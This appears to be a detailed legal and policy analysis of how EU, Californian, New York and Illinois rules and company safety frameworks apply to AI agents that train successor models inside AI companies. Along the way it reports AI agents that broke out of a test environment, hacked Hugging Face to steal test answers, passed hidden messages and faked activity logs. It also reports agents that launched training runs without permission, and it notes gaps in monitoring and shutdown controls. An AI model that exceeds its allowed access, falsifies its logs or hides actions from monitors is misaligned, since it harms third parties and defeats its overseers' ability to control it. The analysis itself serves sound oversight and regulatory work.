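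The Commission takes a similar approach, and it may never need to prove that an agent knows anything. Under its guidelines, a notice may be due before training ends if the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. A company that was monitoring its compute would have seen by 7 March that the run had not stopped, so the notice would be due by 21 March. The Commission could also argue that a company foresees the crossing from the start if it plans to use 90% of the threshold and lets an agent extend runs without limit.

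The weakness in this argument is that Article 52 uses "becomes known", while the New Zealand law used "knows, or ought to know". The Court of Justice might hold the Commission to the narrower wording. Treating the agent's knowledge as the company's would best serve the rule's purpose, but it would also require the biggest stretch of the text. A court that wanted to help the Commission would more likely rely on the duty to monitor, which would achieve most of the same result.

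The choice between these dates may affect the fine less than the duty to notify, because the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. A company that discovered the crossing on 20 March and gave notice the next day would probably not be fined unless its monitoring was poor. If its staff had noticed only on 30 March, the notice would be late whichever date applied. The Commission would then want to know why nobody had checked a cluster that should have been free since 7 March.

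Companies should take the figures for this monitoring from the cluster, not the agent. In the summer's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to a METR report described by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An agent that misreported its compute use could make a company appear to be below the threshold for weeks.

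### Successors that need no new notice

Once an AI company has notified the Commission of a model, its agents can keep training that model indefinitely without the company having to notify again, because later work by the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle. But a company that persuaded the Commission that a model above the threshold posed no systemic risk must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, as they might if an agent greatly improved the model's reasoning.

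A distilled student that counts as a new model needs no notice if its own total training compute stays below 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it performs as well as a teacher the Commission already knows about. A customer whose agent modifies someone else's systemic-risk model normally has to notify only if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A new pre-training run above the threshold is the clearest case for a new notice.

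In California, the main trigger is deployment. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and lets each large developer describe in its own safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. If an agent improves a released model slightly every night, perhaps no single version will qualify. Giving a successor model to another firm mainly so that the firm can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

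A successor that stays inside the company appears, at most, in the three-monthly summaries. These cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that duties of this kind reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess internal use and to do what they describe, but the developers write those frameworks themselves.

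### When losing control counts as an incident

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of four things:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

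For the second kind, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois use the same four categories.

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of this definition. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first three categories, and it was unclear in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to finish the task. They think the required increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy.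 An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

Both judgements came before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August. Those findings included faked logs, which make it much easier to call the agents' behaviour deceptive. The catastrophic-risk element is still open to argument, but the case for a report is now stronger. A developer's 15 days could in principle start when it learns such facts about an old event.

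This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection, which is that reporting is meant to bring out the details of an incident, but a company must already know those details to tell whether the law requires a report. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

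The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would set a lower threshold for reporting. It treats loss of control and theft of model weights as critical safety incidents whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a continuing violation. Large developers would also have to file a disclosure statement every year or pay $10,000 a day. The bill would very probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

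Neither SB 53 nor the bill defines loss of control. The omission matters more under the bill because it requires a report even if no one is injured. When the agent fine-tuned a copy of a model on tax documents overnight without permission, the company lost track of what the agent was doing. But an engineer could have stopped it with one command, so it is a stretch to say that the company had lost control. The agent that extended the training run in March is a similar case. If either agent had copied weights to an outside server, the bill's rule on weights would have required a report, however loss of control is defined.

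If "loss of control" covered every unrequested training job, it would produce many reports about minor events. Arnold and Llerena suggest deciding what to report by how much the information would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would include unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Under this criterion, an overnight fine-tune might merit a line in a periodic report, while a successor that an agent had deliberately hidden would merit much more.

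California and New York start the clock at different points. Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED. California's 15 days run from when the developer *discovers* an incident, so they would not have started while Hugging Face was dealing with the damage. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If a company finds suspicious traffic from its agents on a Monday and confirms the cause on Friday, its New York report may be due on Thursday. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and under New York's test a regulator would want to know exactly what it saw.

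### Reports and enforcement since August 2026

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. A break-in at a software company does not clearly fit any of these categories. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific. It gives signatories five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

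Accounts of the summer's incidents show that it is still unsettled when a company must report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act did require a report on the Hugging Face attack but may not require one for future incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI filed under the Act, perhaps without having to. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. It is sensible for companies to file when in doubt, but the Commission can hardly depend on them to do so.

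The AI Office has used its new powers mainly to ask questions. Mätzler reports that its formal requests in August included additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Bot Mutiny. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, 高 reports. The Office can now also hear from whistleblowers, companies that build on other firms' models and the public, which should help it learn of training runs that a provider fails to notice or chooses not to mention.

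California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The allegation concerns the simplest duty in the law, SB 53, since a company always knows when it has deployed a model. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

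*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The public will see little of what companies file, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. In August, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. After 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed.

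## Do the rules reach a successor that never leaves the company?

Many of these duties begin when a company releases a model, but a company can make heavy use of a model it never releases. Suppose an agent at an AI company trains a model only to help build the next one. This in-house model writes synthetic data, designs experiments and launches training runs. When the next model is ready to sell, the company deletes the in-house model, which no customer has ever used.

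California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use. The EU AI Act never mentions internal deployment, so whether it applies depends on how several of its definitions, exclusions and recitals are read together.

An in-house model can be riskier than one on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may have permission to change code or start training runs. Customers, journalists and independent researchers can notice problems with a public chatbot, but they never see an internal model.

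### Four ways into the EU AI Act

The most detailed case that the Act can apply is in the May 2026 version of Pistillo's chapter. He works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and has argued for more oversight of internal deployment, so he is not neutral. But he sets out the counterarguments at length and treats the question as open.

Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, wherever they are based. This includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act doesn't define "supply", which Pistillo takes to mean making available. On that reading, if the company gives its engineers in Dublin access to an agent built on the in-house model, it has supplied the system for its own use, and the intended purpose is whatever the company built it for. This is Pistillo's strongest argument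 about systems, because nothing in the definition requires a customer. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) takes a narrower view of how the Act treats companies' internal research, but agrees that putting into service covers systems developed for in-house use.

Pistillo also considers a broad reading of "placing on the market", which means first supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation extends it to goods for use in a trader's own business. If the AI Act uses the term as broadly, a company places a model on the market by giving it to its own staff. Pistillo doubts this reading because it departs from the ordinary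 meaning of a market and would make "putting into service" nearly redundant.

He finds some support in the European Commission's guidelines, which list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. However, he omits the rest of the example, which limits it to processes that a company needs in order to supply others with a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The guidelines therefore support a narrower claim than his, though that claim may still cover a model that helps to build a product.

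The Act also applies to deployers in the EU, so it could cover the company's Irish subsidiary if that subsidiary uses a system its parent built in California. Pistillo suggests that individual staff might count as deployers too, but an engineer uses the system under the employer's authority, so the employer is the more natural deployer.

The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company uses an internal system to automate AI research abroad and shares the results with staff in the EU, who use them in their work.

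Except for the wide reading of "placing on the market", these arguments bring only the AI system under the Act, which changes little. The Act's heaviest duties for systems concern high-risk uses, and training AI models is not one of them. The more important duties here, such as documenting a general-purpose model and reducing systemic risk, belong to the provider of the *model*. Belitz explains in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that the Act applies to the provider of a general-purpose model only once the model has been placed on the market. Pistillo accepts this general rule but argues that a company can place a model on the market without selling it.

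### When using a model counts as placing it on the market

His better argument for models relies on Recital 97. If a company integrates its own general-purpose model into its own AI system and then markets that system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The company in the example makes its in-house model part of an AI system by giving it tools, permissions and access to the cluster, then puts that system into service for its own use in the EU. The model therefore counts as placed on the market, and the company is its provider. The Commission repeats this rule in its guidelines, so the AI Office will presumably apply it.

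The rule depends on whether the model is integrated into a system. A model becomes a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface, and an agent that writes code and starts training runs plainly has those. But if a company only averages the model's weights with another model's, or uses them as the starting point for the next training run, nobody runs the model as part of a system. Pistillo accepts that a model outside any system may stay outside the Act until release. A distillation teacher is harder to classify because it needs software to feed it prompts and store its answers, though a few lines of code may be enough.

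Relying on a recital is also a problem because the EU Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. Pistillo uses this principle to argue that a different recital cannot widen the Act's research exclusion. A company could use it against him, because the Act's articles define placing on the market as supply on the EU market, and a company that gives a model to its own engineers has arguably not supplied it to anyone. The AI Office could reply that the recital only clarifies an already vague definition. Pistillo adds that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover internal systems built on narrow models but not the most capable systems, which seems backwards.

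### Purely internal processes

Under the same recital, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect anyone's rights.

Training a model for sale is hard to describe as purely internal. If the in-house model wrote most of the next model's training data, customers are buying something that would not exist without it. But "essential" is a high standard, and if the in-house model only ran some experiments that engineers could have done a month later, the company could fairly call it useful but not essential. Companies will find this harder to argue as agents take over more of the work.

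The condition about rights could matter even if the in-house model contributes little. For example, if the model reads customers' conversations to pick out good training examples, the process affects the customers' right to data protection even though it is internal.

The exclusion may not cover the most capable models. According to the recital's next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This makes most sense as a limit on the exclusion. A company could argue that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply once a model is on the market, but then the word "always" would add almost nothing. The sentence matters here because a model good enough to help build a frontier company's next product will often be a fine-tuned version of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

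### Research that leads to a product

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. The Act does not define scientific research, but one of its recitals contrasts it with "product-oriented" research.

Pistillo separates scientific research from product-oriented research by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include scaling up production in a pilot plant. Pistillo concludes that the scale and purpose of AI research could both matter. Training a small model to behave deceptively, so that researchers can study deception safely, would be scientific research. So would designing a model whose internal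 calculations are easier to understand. Work on getting more out of a company's processors, or on fixing weaknesses in its current products, would be product-oriented.

The comparison is weak where it relies on scale. As Pistillo acknowledges, the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law takes a broad view of scientific research without referring to scale. Purpose is a better guide to what counts as research, though a learning method that a company first studies for its own sake may end up in its next product.

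The in-house model fails the purpose test at any scale, because the company built it to help produce a model for sale. The words "specifically developed" also make it hard for real research to qualify. Anthropic's study of whether weak models can supervise strong ones was scientific by most standards, but the company did not develop Claude solely for research. Pistillo leaves open whether a system built specially for research could qualify even if the model inside it has other uses.

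Companies are more likely to rely on Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its release or first use. Wernick and Meding write that this seems to protect commercial AI providers' internal research and development. They quote a Commission web page to similar effect, and the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who considers the Act "largely not applicable to research activities".

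Pistillo answers that the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers work *on* a model, not work done *with* it. The exclusion applies while the company is training the in-house model. Once that model starts to train the next one, the company has put the in-house model into service, even though the next model is still under development. The company could object that the exclusion covers "any" development activity, including the use of tools to develop the next model.

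Pistillo has the better argument. Under one of the Act's recitals, an AI system that people may use for research and development remains subject to the Act unless it was built solely for scientific research. That recital would be pointless if Article 2(8) already excluded every tool used in research. The Commission's statement is also consistent with his reading, because it refers to research before a product is marketed "or put into operation".

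It can still be hard to tell when the exclusion ends. During late-stage training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of the model for provisional use, so the model was in development and in use at the same time. An earlier summary by Apollo Research put pre-training and post-training before any deployment outside the Act, but Pistillo's chapter leaves open whether the exclusion covers all of that work. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) notes, which would make it harder for a company to claim the exclusion by describing months of work on its live systems as a test.

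### The company's best argument

Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model any model that, before its placement on the market, is "used for research, development or prototyping activities". This exclusion depends on what people use the model for, so Pistillo cannot answer this point by distinguishing work on a model from work done with it. A model whose only job is to develop another model fits the wording very well.

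He again relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once the company has built it into a system and put that system into service. Any later use is then no longer "before" placement on the market. But recital 97 applies only to general-purpose models. If Article 3(63) has already excluded the in-house model from that category, the model cannot count as placed on the market under the recital. The result depends on which rule is applied first, and the Act does not specify the order.

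The company has an advantage because its exclusion is in an article, while the AI Office would be relying on a recital. But the same recital limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The AI Office could also argue that "before" implies a later release, since otherwise a company could use a model for years and claim it was still at the research stage.

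A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the rules cover a model that only trains the next one. The AI Office would have a much stronger case if the model also drafted contracts or helped with the company's ordinary software, because research would not be its sole purpose. This is odd because training successors is the use that worries Pistillo most.

The policy arguments are also fairly balanced. EU product law mostly does not apply until a company supplies a product or starts to use it, and a company that had to document every experimental model might run fewer experiments. Wernick and Meding say the Act leaves companies relatively free to experiment, provided that the finished product complies. On the other side, Kwon and Casper argue that internal models shape everything a company later releases. They point out that nuclear inspectors work on site and that drug companies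 must submit trial protocols before testing, so regulation in those fields starts before a product reaches the public.

The Commission has not settled the matter. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, stakeholders have asked the Commission for more detail on the research exclusions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. Guidance on those subjects may not help AI companies much.

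### If all the agents run outside the EU

Suppose the company runs all its research agents in Texas and gives nobody in Europe access to them. Putting a system into service for one's own use requires use in the EU, and even the wide reading of placing on the market requires use on the EU market. There is no deployer in the EU either, so the only remaining argument that the rules apply is the one about output.

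If the agents' reports or code went to an office in Paris, staff there would be using the output in the EU, but the company can easily avoid sending them there. A bolder argument is that the next model is itself an output of the in-house model, which customers use in the EU when they buy access to it. The Act gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. Synthetic data is content, but the company used it in Texas, and a finished model is not much like anything else on the list.

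Even if the argument succeeded, it would bring only the AI system under the Act. The rule on output does not mention models, and under recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market only if the system containing it is on the market or in service. The Act's model duties therefore almost certainly do not apply to this in-house model, however capable it is.

The position changes if one engineer in Dublin logs in and starts a job on the Texas cluster. Pistillo notes that it is still unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union", but both the engineer and the use are in the EU in the ordinary sense. A company that wanted to avoid the question could cut off its European staff's access, which would reduce its legal risk without making the model any safer.

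### What the company must disclose about the next model

The company's duties for the next model are a separate question, because it intends to sell that model in the EU. Its systemic-risk duties can therefore begin while that model is still in development. Pistillo warns against confusing these early duties, which concern a model the Act covers, with the question of whether the Act covers a purely internal model.

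The AI Office can still learn about an in-house model through the duties that apply to the next model. The technical documentation for a general-purpose model must describe its training process, and an accurate description would mention an in-house model that had run the training or written much of the data. The AI Office can request this documentation wherever the training took place.

Companies that have signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice accept more specific duties. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory's report on a model must describe how people have used it and are expected to use it, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Under Measure 7.3, the report must also outline the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that the signatory intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. Appendix 1.3 lists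 "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk.

Even if every agent ran in Texas, the company in the example would therefore have to disclose any plan to have the next model train the one after it, or to have the company's agents keep improving the next model after release.

The code also covers a signatory's own use of a model within its scope. The signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. But if the in-house model is outside the Act, the code does not require the company to test it. The company might then test the next model for its ability to automate research and never test the model that is already doing the research. This could be a significant gap, because METR found that companies' internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best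 public ones.

Kwon and Casper identify two further weaknesses. First, the detailed report is due when a company places a model on the market, whereas the main document for internal systems is the company's more general safety framework. Second, the company decides whether a change to a model is material enough to require a new assessment.

### Internal use in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 avoids most of the EU's difficulties because its definition of a frontier developer does not depend on release, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". Its definitions also do not depend on where the training takes place, so moving the agents to Texas would not by itself take a California company outside the law. However, an in-house model is a frontier model only if it was itself trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a small specialised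 model that trains much larger ones would not qualify.

In AGORA's copy of the law, a large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use and how it protects unreleased weights, including from its own staff. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must publish this framework even if its only frontier model is internal, and must send the state regular summaries of its internal-use assessments.

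A company has to publish information about a particular model only if it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. The company in the example would not have to publish a transparency report on its in-house model, or even tell the public that the model existed. People could read how the company manages internal models in general without learning which ones it has. If an incident occurred, the report to the state would have to indicate whether the incident involved internal use, but the public would not see that report.

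Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 does not define "extensively". If two engineers run 10,000 copies of the in-house model for a week, the use is extensive if measured by the amount of work, but not by the number of users. The developer writes its own framework, so it can choose the measure that suits it. The effect of that choice is limited because the separate duty to manage risks from internal use applies however extensive the use is.

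In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found that New York's provisions were nearly identical to California's and left the same word undefined. In March, New York adopted replacement text that keeps the main features. The state will learn from registration which companies to watch, but as Kwon and Casper note, registration does not identify those companies' internal systems.

Illinois also covers internal use, and from 2028 its annual audits could address Kwon and Casper's main complaint about California and New York, which is that nobody independent checks what companies report about their internal models. An auditor in Illinois could at least ask which internal models a company has and compare the answer with the company's framework.

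A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would do less than any of the three state laws. It would require evaluations of scheming and loss of control, but Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators could enforce it only when a company releases a system externally. The company in the example could keep using its in-house model without any evaluation.

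## How do AI companies govern agents that train models inside them?

AI companies write most of the rules for their internal models. If a model trains its successor and the company then deletes the older model, regulators might never examine it, so the company's own controls matter a great deal.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes dangerous levels of capability and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic has issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) this year, and on 2 December it still listed July's version 3.4 as the newest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind last made major changes to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September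 2025.

In November, OpenAI also explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it controls models between training and release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it in detail.

### Controls on a training project

An agent needs computing power to train a model, but no company appears to have published a limit on how much an agent may use without asking a person. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the closest thing, a system that tracks every research job that runs a model, including the attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. The system checks whether each job has permission to run the model, and staff can withdraw that permission.

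The agent also needs a model's weights. In 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to grant access to weights only temporarily, for a stated reason, and with more than one party's authorisation. Staff would also have to confirm requests with a physical authentication device. That is a sensible precaution with agents, because an agent can use an employee's password but can't easily touch a device on their desk.

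Companies have published less about who approves a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear companies write. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on the details.

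The proposal covers only frontier runs, so it would miss a small job like the overnight fine-tune on tax documents. But OpenAI has shown it will delay a large run. 日本時事新聞 reports that in August OpenAI disclosed it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.

OpenAI has published the clearest rules on when staff may use a new model. It has three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, staff train, test and use the model only in isolated environments. After the first review, they can use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to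 see how the model behaves.

These stages work less well for a model that trains other models. Staff may already use a model during the research stage, so it could apparently help train a successor without ever passing the first review. Such use can be extensive. OpenAI's example of large-scale research is a team of 10,000 agents that it set to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it does not yet trust alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. But a model cut off from the internet can still damage a successor being trained in the same environment.

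Anthropic also reviews models before internal use, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on that process. The public may learn about a model only later. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The model may already have been in use for some time before the determination. Anthropic's regular risk reports, published every three to six months, must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

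Google DeepMind used to carry out safety case reviews only before public launches. In September 2025 it extended them to large-scale internal deployments, but only for models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

The companies are vaguest about what an agent may change in its successor's training. Anthropic's policy warns that models widely used inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their successors' safety. It recommends restricting models' access and reviewing code across the industry, and the *Risk Report* lists code reviews among Anthropic's own measures. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent to run a tool that catches risky actions and refers them to the employee. These measures don't specify what an agent may never change without a person's approval, such as how a successor's safety tests are scored. Code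 review also becomes harder as the volume of code grows, and Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges.

Anthropic has the most ambitious plan for logging. It aims to keep central logs of all critical AI development work, a state it calls "eyes on everything". AI would search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or models, and training data or processes that conflict with Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The check on training data comes closest to a rule about what agents may put into a successor. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that very capable models might manipulate the evidence people use to judge them.

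OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce during research, and all internal use of those models with tools. Either company's logs would be most useful if they came from infrastructure that agents cannot alter, because OpenAI's agents faked some of their activity logs during the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI has also published the most about stopping agents. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to stop a job, and output also stops if Control Room fails. The halt works even if the researcher who wrote the program included no way to stop it. The 35 seconds do not include the time staff take to decide. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had reached the internet, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused its most advanced training until October.

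The switch may also not stop all training. Control Room covers jobs in which a model produces output, but fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does not require the model to produce any. If an agent had already launched such a job, stopping the agent might leave the training running.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, approve each risk report and make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A responsible person is easier to name at Anthropic, because "leadership" at OpenAI could mean several people.

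### Thresholds for automated AI research

The frameworks also set thresholds for how far AI may automate AI research before the company must do more. The OpenAI entries below come from the framework that OpenAI is now rewriting.

| Company and level | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Planned measures on security, logging and testing, and outside review of risk reports |
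| OpenAI, High | The model is worth as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a safety case review |
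| Google DeepMind, automation | The model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Still stronger security and a safety case review |

Google's automation level is probably easier to reach than the first of Anthropic's two tests, because automating one team is easier than replacing a company's whole research staff.

Anthropic's second test requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Automation must also be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9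 × 9).

In July, Anthropic clarified that a model does not pass this test if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Because the test measures how fast AI improves, agents could do much more of Anthropic's training without a model passing it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rated the risk from automated AI research as low. Anthropic judged that the model was well below the level of its human researchers and engineers and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. METR's tests supported this. The company was less confident about alignment, where it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

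METR's October assessment, which led Cotra to conclude that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, makes the first judgement harder to defend. Anthropic can reply that its threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, while METR's estimate of nearly double the historical rate covers only clearly defined tasks. The dispute continued with the next model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its November system card and discusses this risk under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic conceded in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

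In August 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 was below the company's High level for self-improvement. A year later, its research organisation was using more than three agent workdays for every human workday, which seems close to giving each researcher a capable assistant. Google found in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of its levels, but that model is now a generation old.

Only OpenAI's Critical level leads directly to a halt. Commitments to stop development used to be normal, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them among the features that companies' policies shared in 2025. Anthropic's first policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI.

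If a model crosses its automation threshold, Anthropic now commits to delaying it in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over all its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic can still pause at other times, but has not promised to.

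### What outsiders have found

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. According to Secure AI Now's newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found that agents inside these companies had plausible "means, motive, and opportunity" to run without people's knowledge or permission, and documented 44 incidents in which agents cheated, overreached or otherwise misbehaved. That number can include only incidents that somebody noticed, so it is a poor guide to how common such behaviour is.

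METR estimated that internal models are two months ahead of public ones on average. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as in METR's earlier measurements, a model two months ahead can complete tasks about 40% longer. Two months is also less than the shortest interval between Anthropic's regular risk reports, so a model could start work inside the company and reach the public between two reports.

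METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising than the current practice of assessing a single model when it goes on sale. Company-wide assessments are a particularly good idea where agents train models, because a release assessment may never cover the model that did the training. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out what such an assessment could cover, including whether training hides evidence of worse behaviour and whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models.

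OpenAI has agreed to something similar. In November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include discussions with employees, rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for resolving disputes. This could make OpenAI's controls much easier to check, but OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the terms with them.

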